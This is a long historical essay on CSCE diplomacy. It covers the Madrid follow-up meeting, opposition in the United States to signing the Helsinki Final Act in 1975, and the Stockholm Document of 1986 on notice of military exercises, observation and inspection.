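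Two days later the foreign ministers of Yugoslavia, Austria, Sweden and Cyprus proposed a timetable that began with a week of open speeches and a week of closed debate. Five working groups would then review the record until the sixth week. The West accepted at once, although the timetable allowed a shorter review than it wanted and did not guarantee another meeting after Madrid. The Soviet Union agreed on 14 November.

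Delegates then put forward more than 80 proposals. The most important was a French plan for a conference on military confidence-building measures covering Europe as far as the Urals. Western governments would accept it only alongside new commitments on human rights. By July 1981 the delegates had nearly finished the text on trade and had provisional wording on family reunification, but they were still divided over human rights and the area the military measures would cover. During the summer recess the N+N wrote a complete draft of a concluding document, known as RM39, which let each government see what it would receive in return for each concession. The draft narrowed the gap on both human rights and the area of coverage.

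On 13 December 1981, while the delegations were negotiating the draft, the Polish government imposed martial law and interned leaders of the independent trade union Solidarity. The session ended five days later.

Over the winter the Soviet government used the neutral draft, RM39, against the West by announcing that it accepted the text as a basis for negotiation. In February 1982 its delegation tried to carry on as if the crackdown in Poland had not happened, but Western foreign ministers came to Madrid to denounce it. NATO governments disagreed about whether to suspend the talks or keep them going as a means of pressure. They settled on three conditions for resuming negotiations: the release of prisoners, a dialogue between the Polish government, the Church and Solidarity, and the end of martial law. In the drafting group their delegates sat in silence. On 12 March the meeting adjourned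 for eight months.

When the Madrid meeting resumed in November 1982, Poland had not met the conditions, but Western governments were ready to negotiate if the East made a genuine effort. They returned to the neutral draft. Denmark, speaking for the European Community, introduced five amendments that took account of Poland, Afghanistan and the treatment of dissidents. In March 1983 the neutral and non-aligned (N+N) states presented a revised draft, RM39, with some of the Western language on trade unions, religion and journalists. The revision left out a meeting of experts on human contacts, which the West considered essential. The N+N states said that they had done their part and that East and West must settle any further changes directly.

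The West accepted the revised draft as a basis for negotiation on 27 April. The East accepted it on 6 May on condition that nobody altered it. This put Western governments in the awkward position of holding up the neutrals' compromise, because they still wanted to change four words and add passages on the jamming of foreign broadcasts and on the experts' meeting. Two of the four words were in a passage encouraging "genuine and positive" efforts to carry out the Final Act, which the neutrals meant as support for citizens who monitored their governments. Western diplomats expected Soviet officials to say that these citizens' efforts were not genuine or positive.

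On 17 June the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, called the heads of delegation to his residence and proposed a division of the remaining points. The United States accepted reluctantly. Moscow, which had firmly opposed the experts' meeting, sent new instructions, and on 1 July Kovalev said his delegation could work with the Spanish proposal. By 15 July every state but Malta had agreed. The concluding document set up the Stockholm conference on military measures and the experts' meeting in Bern, and it contained the first CSCE commitment on trade unions, but it did not mention jamming.

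### How much the neutrals mattered

On a generous view, the conference might not have survived without the N+N. *The CSCE Follow-up Meeting in Vienna (1986-1989)* (2020) argues that the group's mere existence helped keep the process alive in the early 1980s. Their draft at Madrid survived nineteen months of hostility, so governments did not have to start from rival texts when they were ready to bargain again. Gilde adds that each side found it easier to accept a proposal from a third party than the same proposal from its opponent.

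The sceptical view rests mainly on timing. Fry thinks agreement at Madrid became possible in 1983 because the Soviet Union and West Germany both wanted the security conference before NATO began installing new nuclear missiles that autumn. They had opposite policies on the missiles, and each expected the conference to help its own. The last compromise came from the prime minister of Spain, which had joined NATO the year before. *Where Cold War warriors talked to one another*, an article in the Austrian science magazine scilog, credits the Belgrade and Madrid meetings only with keeping the channels of communication open.

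Belgrade is the best evidence for the sceptics, because the same states used much the same methods there and achieved very little. Fischer and Gilde disagree about why. Fischer holds that the N+N draft of February 1978 failed largely because it was too Western. Gilde thinks this misreads the sequence of events. The NATO states could not agree on a text of their own until 21 February, so for three weeks there was no agreed Western text to compare the N+N draft with, and it looked like a Western text itself. On 15 February France circulated a shorter rival draft, mainly, in Gilde's view, because its president wanted a diplomatic success before the March elections. The Soviet delegation would not accept any mention of human rights.

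Gilde's explanation is more convincing. He concludes that mediation needs a basic willingness to compromise on both sides, and that this was missing at Belgrade. All the N+N except Yugoslavia were Western in their politics and economies, but this was equally true at Madrid, where mediation worked. The group also lost cohesion "just when it mattered most", as Gilde puts it, borrowing Fischer's phrase about the Geneva talks. In the final weeks at Belgrade, the Swiss broke ranks and called for a two- or three-page document, while Yugoslavia kept presenting drafts that it had not discussed with its partners.

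Still, the sceptical case is easy to overstate, because superpower willingness was clearly necessary at Madrid but not obviously sufficient. After three years of talks, the two sides could barely discuss Poland, and neither had written the text they finally agreed on. Nobody knows how long they would have taken to write one themselves, or whether they would have finished before the missiles arrived.

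### Consensus minus one

The consensus rule allowed a state to break its commitments and then veto any response. In January 1992, with Yugoslavia at war, CSCE ministers meeting in Prague agreed on an exception. In cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments, the other states could adopt political declarations or take other political steps without the consent of the state concerned, but only steps that applied outside its territory. Changing the rules required consensus, so no government, including Yugoslavia's, had objected to the exception.

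The states used the exception to the consensus rule within months of adopting it, over the war in Bosnia. The Committee of Senior Officials suspended Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, on 8 July 1992 and kept the suspension in force on 13 December, according to a footnote in the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1994* (1994). The document still lists Yugoslavia among the participating States. Yugoslavia, which had hosted the first review meeting and helped to lead the N+N, did not return until 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had lost power.

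Suspension took away Yugoslavia's veto, but it also meant that other governments could no longer question its diplomats at the review meetings, which had been the main use of those meetings. Suspension was possible only because no other participant, including Russia, protected Yugoslavia. Consensus minus one still requires every other state to agree, so a violator's one reliable ally can block its suspension.

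## Opposition in the United States and Western Europe to signing in 1975

In July 1975, while Malta was holding up the talks in Geneva, newspapers, senators and immigrant organisations in the United States were urging President Ford not to attend the signing. They thought the West would be accepting Soviet control of Eastern Europe as soon as it signed, and that Moscow would never keep its side of the bargain.

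### The critics' case

Americans of Baltic descent had the most specific grievance. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and the United States had never recognised the annexation. Diplomats commissioned by the last independent governments still represented the three countries in Washington and New York. American officials dealt with Soviet authorities over post and consular business in the Baltic states, and Baltic Americans mostly accepted this. But a memorandum in the Ford Library suggests that Soviet leaders hoped time and détente, the policy of easing tension between the superpowers, would gradually weaken the American position. Baltic Americans feared this too, and they saw a summit at which the president declared Europe's frontiers inviolable as a large step towards it.

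Polish, Ukrainian, Hungarian and Slovak groups had a wider complaint. Some of their leaders compared the trip to Yalta, the 1945 conference at which, in their view, the Western Allies had abandoned Eastern Europe to Stalin. William Safire of the New York Times made the same comparison, according to CEPA (2025), an American policy institute. A contemporary article, *United States Policy Towards Eastern Europe*, said the United States had drifted into recognising Soviet gains of 114,000 square miles from Finland, Poland, Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania.

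Politicians of both parties also criticized the signing. Ronald Reagan, the former governor of California, who was about to challenge Ford for the Republican nomination, said the trip put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator and a leading opponent of détente, called the agreement one-sided and said that presidents should sometimes stay at home. George Ball, who had been under secretary of state to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, was no hardliner. He accepted that the West should not start a world war over Prague, but he saw no need to toast the division of Europe.

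A New York Times editorial made probably the best argument against signing. Moscow would get its summit immediately, while the West would wait years to learn how much it would get in return.

West Germany's opposition Christian Democrats went further than any of the American critics by introducing a motion on 25 July for the Bundestag, the lower house, to call on the government not to sign. They argued that Moscow would use the text's ambiguities to treat the division of Germany as settled, despite the clause on peaceful change, and that the promises on human contacts were too weak to be worth the risk. The governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats voted the motion down. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher, the new Conservative leader, warned in a speech on 26 July that Soviet forces had kept growing throughout détente.

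### The mail and the Solzhenitsyn affair

The historian Sarah Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go*, named after a Wall Street Journal editorial of 23 July, reports that a sample of White House correspondence on the conference contained 558 letters against the agreement and 32 in favour. The letters show that opponents were organised and almost no supporters were, but they don't measure public opinion, because angry people write more letters than contented ones and organisations encourage their members to write. Most editorial pages agreed with the opponents, though the Los Angeles Times thought the declaration might be worth having as a code of conduct that Moscow could not ignore "without being called to account".

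The White House took even isolated protests seriously. After the newspaper in Ford's home town of Grand Rapids named one man as a demonstrator, White House staff prepared a letter to him for Ford to sign, although they suspected that the man was not an American citizen (White House, 1975).

Ford had made things worse for himself a few weeks earlier by avoiding Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the novelist whom the Soviet government had expelled in 1974 for his writings about its prisons. Solzhenitsyn spoke at a trade-union dinner in Washington on 30 June. Ford declined to attend, and then declined to receive him, on the advice of officials who feared offending Moscow. His press secretary blamed a crowded schedule, but reporters pointed out that the president had found time for the footballer Pelé. A Washington Post cartoon, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Solzhenitsyn, Alexander*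 (1975) file, mocked Ford with the message that it was all right to come out now.

Ford's staff disagreed about whether he should meet Solzhenitsyn. Dick Cheney, then a White House aide, thought a meeting would help with conservative Republicans. Max Friedersdorf, who handled relations with Congress, wrote to Ford that if détente could not survive a meeting, "it will fall on some other account". But Kissinger asked Ford on 13 July how Americans would feel if Brezhnev entertained someone trying to overthrow the US government. The exchange appears in *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*, a chapter of the published American record. Ford thought the worst was over, but about a week later Solzhenitsyn called the Helsinki agreement a betrayal of Eastern Europe, which ended any chance of an invitation.

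### Ford's defence

On 25 July, the day of the Bundestag motion, Ford met sixteen leaders of East European and other ethnic organisations and seven members of Congress in the Cabinet Room. Edward Derwinski, an Illinois Republican who had helped to arrange the meeting, had advised that an unequivocal statement on the Baltic states could defuse the issue.

Ford defended his decision to sign the Final Act. He said the United States had never recognised the Soviet incorporation of Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, and that signing would not change this. He argued that the document was neither a treaty nor legally binding, and committed the United States to nothing that American law and the UN Charter did not already require. The Eastern governments, by contrast, were publicly promising more freedom than their citizens had, which gave the world a standard for judging them. They had also accepted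 that frontiers could change peacefully. Ford added that Europe would be no worse off if the agreement failed, and that he would rather read the headline "Jerry, Don't Go" than headlines saying the United States had boycotted hopes of peace.

The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records applause followed by doubts. Andras Pogany of the Hungarian Freedom Fighters Association said the Soviets would use the summit as propaganda and that Ford's statement would never get through the Iron Curtain. "Your going to Helsinki is a disappointment to us and we are Republicans," he told the president. Aloysius Mazewski of the Polish National Alliance supported the trip with reservations, because he thought staying away would be a greater catastrophe. Dan Rostenkowski, a Chicago congressman just back from Poland, said people in the street there were excited that Ford was going. He had travelled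 as Ford's representative, and the Polish government had gone out of its way to please him, so his account is weak evidence of what Poles thought.

Ford was right that the Final Act did not formally recognise the annexations. Snyder agrees that the critics were wrong on this point, and the Act's fourth principle rules out recognising any territory taken by unlawful force. But the administration privately conceded part of the critics' political case. Kissinger told Ford in a briefing memorandum that the declarations would give the Soviets "some basis to claim" that everyone had accepted Europe's frontiers. He also noted that Warsaw Pact governments had responded to the text by tightening discipline at home. He expected the solemn ceremony to favour the Soviet Union, whose message that peace had arrived was simpler than the West's.

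Kissinger had a much lower opinion of the conference than Ford ever expressed in public. When Ford took office in August 1974, Kissinger told him that the United States had never wanted the conference and had joined only because its European allies did. He called it "meaningless" and "a grandstand play to the left", according to War on the Rocks, an American website on defence policy.

Partly because of this low regard, the administration had said as little as possible about the talks. When it needed defenders in July 1975, few people knew what was in the text, or that the Soviet Union had already obtained most of what it wanted on borders through its earlier treaty with West Germany. Officials had also kept quiet because they worried that an agreement advertised as the end of the Cold War would win votes for the large cuts in American forces in Europe that Senator Mike Mansfield had been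 proposing since 1966. Ford told Chancellor Schmidt on 28 July that Congress might push for cuts again after the conference. He therefore had to argue that the agreement was worth signing without leading Americans to think it had made Europe safe.

### The missing sentence

At the Cabinet Room meeting, Lev Dobriansky, a Ukrainian-American leader, asked Ford to repeat his statement when he left Andrews Air Force Base. The departure speech that the White House gave to the press included the sentence on the Baltic states. According to Kissinger's biographer Walter Isaacson, whom Snyder cites, Kissinger was furious when he saw the draft, took the sentence as an insult to the Soviets and told two colleagues that heads would roll. Ford left the sentence out when he spoke on 26 July, and reporters, who had the earlier version, wrote about the difference.

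Jackson said that either Brezhnev must have intimidated the president or Kissinger must have cajoled him. Derwinski, who had publicly backed the trip the day before, was soon passing on complaints and asking for a new statement from Helsinki, according to a memorandum of 29 July in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Helsinki Trip* (1975) file. The omission did not change American policy. But Baltic Americans had asked for reassurance because they suspected that Washington would drop the subject to please Moscow, and now it seemed to have done so.

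Ford gave a stronger speech in Helsinki on 1 August than Kissinger had advised. He said history would judge the conference "not by the promises we make, but by the promises we keep". Snyder finds that the speech made little difference to editorials in the United States.

### "There is no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe"

In July 1975 Kissinger told the Polish foreign minister that things should be quieter in the United States after the 1976 elections, but opposition grew much louder before then. In spring 1976 newspapers reported that Kissinger's counsellor, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, had told American ambassadors that the United States should favour a more "organic" relationship between Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Critics took this as proof that the administration had given up on Eastern Europe. A draft answer for Ford, kept in his press secretary's papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential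 Library, said he could not believe the reports represented Sonnenfeldt's views. Reagan came close to winning the Republican nomination, and Ford's supporters let through a plank in the party platform that praised Solzhenitsyn and criticised the Helsinki agreement by name.

Jimmy Carter, Ford's opponent in the general election, also attacked the agreement. In their televised debate on 6 October 1976, Max Frankel of the New York Times suggested to Ford that the United States had virtually signed an agreement in Helsinki accepting Russian dominance in Eastern Europe. Ford replied that the Pope's representative had also signed, and that the Pope would hardly have agreed to that. He then said, "There is no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe." When Frankel gave him a chance to correct himself, Ford said he did not believe the Poles considered themselves dominated.

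Ford seems to have meant what he had been saying for over a year, that the United States did not accept Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. He did not plainly admit the mistake until 12 October. That day the White House (1976) issued a compilation of his statements on the region, going back to the one he had read in the Cabinet Room.

Carter won the popular vote by about two percentage points. He carried Ohio by roughly 11,000 votes and Wisconsin by roughly 35,000, and Ford would have stayed in office had he won both. Both states have large communities of East European descent, so it is possible that the remark lost him the election. But in so close a race, many other things could have done so, including the weak economy and Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. Ford had trailed by some thirty points in the summer, and he kept closing the gap after the debate. His pollsters found that viewers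 they reached that night were not much troubled by the remark, and that opinion turned against him the next day, after heavy news coverage. Snyder's more cautious claim, that the whole controversy over Helsinki contributed to Ford's defeat, is easier to defend. The State Department's historians likewise say only that the struggle over détente influenced the campaign and Ford's prospects.

### No vote in the Senate

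The Senate never voted on the Final Act. The United States, with some support from Britain and West Germany, had insisted on wording to show that it was not a treaty. The UN Charter requires treaties to be registered with the United Nations, and the text provides that the Final Act will not be. The Finnish government sent the Secretary-General a letter to the same effect. The wording was mainly intended to stop Moscow from claiming that the borders now had legal force. It also meant that Ford did not need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which he might well have failed to get. Thirty-four senators could have blocked a treaty, and both Jackson and the Republican right were against him that summer.

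Because the Final Act did not go to a ratification vote, nobody in Congress had a stake in it. To win such a vote, the administration would have had to explain the text clause by clause, months before the summit, and bargain with doubtful senators. It could have offered them a formal declaration on the Baltic states, which would have carried more weight than a sentence in a speech. Without that work, only the agreement's opponents had organised by the time it was signed.

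Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman from New Jersey, visited the Soviet Union in August 1975 and met dissidents and Jews whom the authorities would not let emigrate. When she returned, she introduced a bill to create a commission that would monitor how the signatories kept their promises. Clifford Case sponsored it in the Senate. Kissinger objected that the commission would mix the executive and legislative branches and complicate diplomacy, but Ford signed the bill on 3 June 1976, during his contest with Reagan.

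The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission, had six senators, six representatives and one official each from the departments of State, Defense and Commerce. Its first chairman was Dante Fascell, a Florida Democrat. In May 1975 the House International Relations Committee (1975) had printed a letter to Fascell from the Joint Baltic American Committee, listing the sponsors of resolutions on the Baltic states. People who had written to Congress to complain about the Final Act now had an office there that would use the agreement on their behalf. Opponents could support the commission while still objecting to the signing, because its job was to monitor whether Moscow kept its commitments.

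Some of the critics later changed their minds. Helmut Kohl, who was chairman of the Christian Democrats when they opposed the signature, kept West Germany in the process as chancellor and signed the Charter of Paris in 1990 for a united Germany. Reagan took longer than Congress. In 1975 he had said that all Americans should be against the Final Act, and in 1978 he still complained that it gave the Russians something they had long wanted. In May 1988 he spoke as president in the Helsinki hall where Ford had signed it. He said that many people thought the act had not worked, but "I believe it has", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Cites Soviet Rights Gains but Calls for More*. In the same speech, as JTA's *Reagan Stresses Human Rights in Pre-summit Helsinki Speech* reported, he used the Final Act to argue that security and human rights had to advance together. He then criticised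 the Soviet Union for letting too few people emigrate, which is how Ford, speaking in the Cabinet Room, had proposed using the text.

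## The Stockholm Document of 1986: notification, observation and inspection

Between January 1984 and September 1986, the states' diplomats met in Stockholm and negotiated much stricter rules on military exercises to replace those in the Final Act. The new rules came into force on 1 January 1987.

### The 1975 rules in practice

Under the Final Act, a state was to give 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops. In the Soviet Union, the rule covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along the country's European borders, according to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). Soviet exercises near Moscow therefore required no notice. States could choose whether to announce smaller exercises and whether to invite observers.

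Both alliances kept to the rule on large manoeuvres up to early 1979. By NATO's own count, Western governments also announced fifteen smaller exercises, and they often gave more than the minimum notice. Hungary announced two smaller exercises, one a day ahead and the other on the day it began. Warsaw Pact governments invited observers to five of their nine large manoeuvres, mostly from nearby countries, and turned down Western invitations until late 1977. Lundin (2019), a former Swedish diplomat who worked on disarmament in those years, recalls in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* that people joked that CBM stood for "calorie building meals", because hosts fed observers well and told them very little.

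American officials looked for gaps in the rules too. *Tanks participating in the Reforger 83 "military movement"* (2014), an article on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, draws on declassified State Department cables. It reports that soon after Ford signed the Final Act, political advisers at the State and Defense departments considered describing Reforger, an exercise that brought American units to West Germany, as a "military movement", for which notice was optional. NATO's perfect record may therefore depend partly on what its governments chose to call a manoeuvre.

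The rules worked worst in the Polish crisis, when other governments most needed them. From 4 to 12 September 1981, three months before martial law, the Soviet army held an exercise called Zapad-81 ("West-81") in the western Soviet Union. NATO (1981) rated it the most noteworthy security event since its previous review. According to Hansard (1982), the British government complained that Moscow had given notice only in the most general terms, without the detail the Final Act specified. Such an exercise might have been training, a threat to the Poles or cover for an invasion, and the notice did not help anyone tell which.

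*The Stockholm Talks* (1983, a misprint for January 1984), a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, lists further complaints. Soviet hosts had kept Western observers in prepared stands and given some of them defective binoculars. The Foundation was arguing for caution about the coming conference, but the British government reported something similar. A defence minister told Parliament in July 1984 that the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre in 1979 (Hansard, 1984).

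### What the Madrid mandate required

When governments set up the Stockholm conference at the end of the Madrid meeting, they also set conditions for what it could adopt. The new measures had to be "of military significance and politically binding", have "adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content", and cover the whole of Europe, including the Soviet Union west of the Ural Mountains. The mandate, reprinted in an annex to the Stockholm Conference (1987) text, thus ruled out voluntary measures and measures that nobody could check, which accounted for most of what had gone wrong since 1975.

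The extension to the Urals was a large concession by Moscow, because the territory of the United States and Canada stayed outside the zone. The mandate also exempted fleets exercising on their own, since it covered activity at sea or in the air only if it affected European security and formed part of an activity in Europe that states had to announce. Romania wanted notice of naval movements, and Lundin recalls that American negotiators resisted this as firmly as the Soviet military resisted openness on land.

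A week after the conference opened, NATO proposed six measures: an exchange of information about where each army was stationed, yearly forecasts, 45 days' notice of exercises, observers at all of them, on-site inspection and better communications. The Soviet delegation instead wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, along with nuclear-free zones and a ban on chemical weapons in Europe. Delegates argued about this for eighteen months before they set up working groups at the end of 1985 and began to draft.

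The Soviet side kept one declaration, which restated the duty not to threaten or use force. Robert Barry, who led the American delegation, told Congress's Helsinki Commission that the West had managed to "steal the content" (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). The states promised to refrain from force against any state, whether or not they were allied to it. This contradicted the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in other communist countries, which Moscow had used to justify invading Czechoslovakia. Barry was still very sceptical of such generalities and expected to hold the Soviet Union only to the specific rules.

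### Notice and observers

A state must give all the others written notice at least 42 days before an activity on its territory that involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if the forces are organised as a division or as two or more brigades or regiments. Barry thought this condition made the rule easier to verify, presumably because satellite photographs show a division's vehicles more clearly than its number of soldiers. The threshold is 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute drops. Norway had insisted on a rule for landings because of the Soviet forces on the Kola Peninsula, near its northern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986).

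The notification rule applies to exercises, to troops arriving from outside Europe and to troops gathering in one place. Calling Reforger a movement would therefore no longer have exempted it from notification.

The notice gives the purpose and dates of the activity, the number of troops from each country, the number and type of divisions, the numbers of tanks, large guns and helicopters, and map co-ordinates for each phase. States do not have to name the divisions taking part, though Western governments had been doing so since 1975. Barry took the Soviet refusal on this point as a sign of how limited the new openness was.

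If a military activity involves at least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for a landing or parachute drop, the host must also invite observers from every other participating state. Each state may send two. The host must give the observers maps, daily briefings and transport, show them the main combat units, and let them use their own binoculars once it has examined the equipment. It can still keep them away from restricted sites.

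Alert exercises, which test whether troops can move without warning, are an exception. A state gives notice of them only when the troops set off, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

### The calendar and the limits on large exercises

By 15 November each year, every state sends the others a calendar of the activities it will have to announce in the following year. Each entry gives the activity's size, area, purpose and duration, and a 14-day period in which it will start. A state should keep any activities it adds later "as few as possible".

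The neutral and non-aligned states had discussed something more ambitious. Lundin visited other governments with a table that allowed a state to hold larger exercises if it announced them earlier. Western governments would not accept this without exceptions, since they wanted to keep the option of very large alert exercises. The final text has a simpler version. States may not hold an activity of more than 40,000 troops unless it is in the annual calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they also announced it by 15 November two calendar years earlier.

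The deadlines are fixed dates, so the usual summary of these rules as one year's and two years' notice is only roughly right. An exercise of 80,000 troops on 1 January 1990 would need to be announced by 15 November 1988, 412 days earlier. The same exercise at the end of December 1990 would need more than two years' notice. A state planning an exercise of 50,000 troops for New Year's Day is also supposed to announce it 412 days ahead, but the rules forbid the exercise only if it is missing from the calendar, which the other states receive just 47 days before the exercise.

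Despite these gaps, the limits addressed the danger shown in 1968. A government that wanted to mass 80,000 troops beside a neighbour in response to a political crisis would have had to announce the exercise more than a year earlier, probably before the crisis began. One weak point is that the wording does not make clear whether the limits apply to alert exercises.

### Inspection without right of refusal

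Any state that doubts another's compliance can ask to inspect a particular area of that state's territory. It must give its reasons, but the other state cannot delay the inspection by disputing them. The inspected state must agree within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request. The team of up to four inspectors can split into two groups and has 48 hours from its arrival in the area. Inspectors can travel by land or air, take photographs and return to the same place as often as they like. The inspecting state then sends its report to all the other participating states.

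The area under inspection can be no larger than an army would need for an exercise. The inspected state may close off military installations and sensitive points, but it must keep the closed areas small and may not use them to hide an activity it should have announced.

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same state. The seven Warsaw Pact countries had to accept at most 21 a year between them, and the Soviet Union, with by far the most territory, had the same limit as Luxembourg. Allies could also have cheated by using up each other's quotas. If Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland had each inspected the Soviet Union in January, Moscow could have refused all other inspections for the rest of the year. In a statement annexed to the document, the chairman recorded an understanding that states would not use their alliances to get round the inspection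 system.

The two sets of rules compare as follows.

| Subject | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet territory covered | A border strip 250 km deep | Everything west of the Urals |
| Notice required from | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for landings and parachute drops |
| Activities covered | Manoeuvres; other movements at each state's discretion | Exercises, arrivals and concentrations of troops |
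| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | If the host chooses to invite them | All states, from 17,000 troops (5,000 for landings and parachute drops) |
| Yearly calendar | None | By 15 November for the following year |
| Very large exercises | No limit | Over 40,000 troops only if in the calendar; over 75,000 only if announced a year earlier still |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal |
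| Status | Politically binding, but voluntary | Politically binding and obligatory |

### An exercise of 18,000 troops

Suppose country A plans a two-division exercise with 18,000 troops and 250 tanks from 12 to 20 September 1988. The 1975 rules would not have required it to tell anyone, but the Stockholm rules set the following timetable.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 November 1987 | Last day for A to list the exercise in its calendar, with a start between, say, 5 and 18 September |
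| 1 August 1988 | Last day for A to give 42 days' notice; it invites observers from the 34 other states at the same time |
| 22 August | Last day for the other states to accept and name up to two observers each, if the invitations went out on 1 August |
| 12 September | The exercise starts with 15,000 troops in the field |
| 14 September | The number passes 17,000, and A must have the observation programme running |
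| 18 September | The number falls below 17,000 for the last time, and A may send the observers home |
| 20 September | The exercise ends |

Suppose that country B has satellite photographs that seem to show four divisions in the field. B asks for an inspection at 9 a.m. on 14 September. A must agree by 9 a.m. on the 15th and let the inspectors in by 9 p.m. that evening. If the inspectors reach the area at 6 a.m. on the 16th, they must finish by 6 a.m. on the 18th, just under four days after B's request. If they find four divisions and 45,000 troops, the rules forbid the exercise, because A's calendar listed one of 18,000.

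### Why Moscow accepted inspection

Early in the conference, Oleg Grinevsky, the head of the Soviet delegation, tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that openness would help the Soviet Union by exposing NATO's aggressive policies. Grinevsky described the conversation in a memoir published more than twenty years later, which Lundin quotes. Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent exercise, with five black arrows running into West Germany and shading along the border where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. He said the Soviet Union would not wait for an attack as it had in 1941 ("We shall open the offence ourselves") and therefore could not let anyone watch its exercises. If Grinevsky's recollection is accurate, Soviet secrecy protected a particular war plan, and Western governments had been right to worry about what the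 exercises were for.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and within months Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience, replaced Gromyko as foreign minister. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, argues that Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky brought about the decision on inspection despite opposition from the KGB and the military. Shevardnadze listened to his negotiators and gave them more freedom. But Soviet diplomacy changed little in practice for months after Gorbachev announced his disarmament proposals in January 1986, and a dispute between the foreign ministry and the General Staff made the Soviet negotiating position unpredictable. Hotta also finds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not the decisive factor.

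Lundin likewise writes that the new leadership gave the military "harsh instructions" to accept inspections. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had succeeded Ogarkov in 1984, was by then chief of the General Staff. He did not oppose disarmament in general, as his staff had drafted Gorbachev's January plan to abolish nuclear weapons.

Grinevsky announced the change of policy when the talks resumed in August 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks* quotes him as saying that, until the yearly quota was used up, "we would have to accept them". Akhromeyev came to Stockholm at the end of the month and told the conference the same. Western delegates knew that the main resistance came from his officers, so his word probably counted for more than a diplomat's.

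Soviet negotiators had earlier insisted on a permanent consultative body, and NATO had expected to accept one in exchange for inspection. Barry said that the allies had been interested in such a body mainly because they thought it might make inspection easier for Moscow to accept. Allied defence ministries disliked the idea because they feared it would hamper NATO's response in a crisis. Once the Soviet Union accepted inspection without it, the neutral states also lost interest, and the proposal for a standing security forum lapsed.

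The two sides still had to agree on whose aircraft the inspectors would use. The Soviet Union wanted the inspected country to supply the planes and crews. NATO governments feared that the host might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported on 2 September. NATO had first wanted to use the inspecting state's aircraft, and now proposed planes from neutral countries. On 17 September, two days before the deadline, the New York Times reported that Washington was prepared to accept Soviet aircraft. Steny Hoyer, the Helsinki Commission's co-chairman, asked Barry whether the leak was the reason the West did not get neutral planes. Barry thought it had done damage but probably not that much, since the Eastern delegations had already hardened their position and were planning to refuse to draft anything on the subject until time ran out.

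Under the final text, the inspecting and inspected states choose the aircraft by mutual agreement, which Barry took to mean the inspected state's aircraft. The inspectors decide the route, speed and height, and one of them may check the navigation instruments at any time. These safeguards help if the crew flies to the wrong place, but not if the plane breaks down.

The delegates stopped the clock on the evening of 19 September, because the mandate required them to finish that day. They settled the thresholds on the 21st, with NATO accepting higher figures than it wanted, and adopted the document on the 22nd. The West obtained a threshold between 10,000 and 15,000 troops, more than 21 days' notice and on-site inspections. The Heritage Foundation had listed all three among the measures Washington should ask for, although it predicted in 1984 that a conference of 35 states with a consensus rule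 would tend to produce the least meaningful measures. NATO's main unmet demand was an exchange of information about where each army was stationed.

### The first year

The first exercise that Western officers watched took place in western Czechoslovakia in early February 1987. At least a dozen attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st War Games Observed Under East-West Pact* (1987). The 1975 rules still applied to activities that began in the first 42 days of the year, but governments had promised to apply the new ones as far as they could, and Czechoslovakia apparently did.

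States gave notice of nearly 60 exercises in 1987, compared with 72 in the whole period from 1975 to 1986, by Richter's count. About a third of the 60 involved more than 17,000 troops and so were open to observers. Before the document took effect, Western military experts expected the Warsaw Pact alone to announce about 80 a year. The Pact's governments announced only about 30, either because the experts had guessed wrong or because the armies kept more of their exercises below 13,000 troops.

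Between April and October, about 30 NATO officers watched nine Warsaw Pact exercises and about 40 Warsaw Pact officers watched eight of NATO's. The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) found NATO's staff satisfied, though a West German officer said they had learned little new about Warsaw Pact forces. The Poles were the most co-operative hosts. Soviet officers kept strictly to the rules and pointed out their command posts without letting anyone in, while NATO commanders invited their visitors inside to look at the maps. Some of the Eastern officers had never met Western soldiers. Lundin remembers an East German colonel asking a West German tank soldier where he came from, and the silence when the soldier answered "drüben" ("over there"), meaning East Germany.

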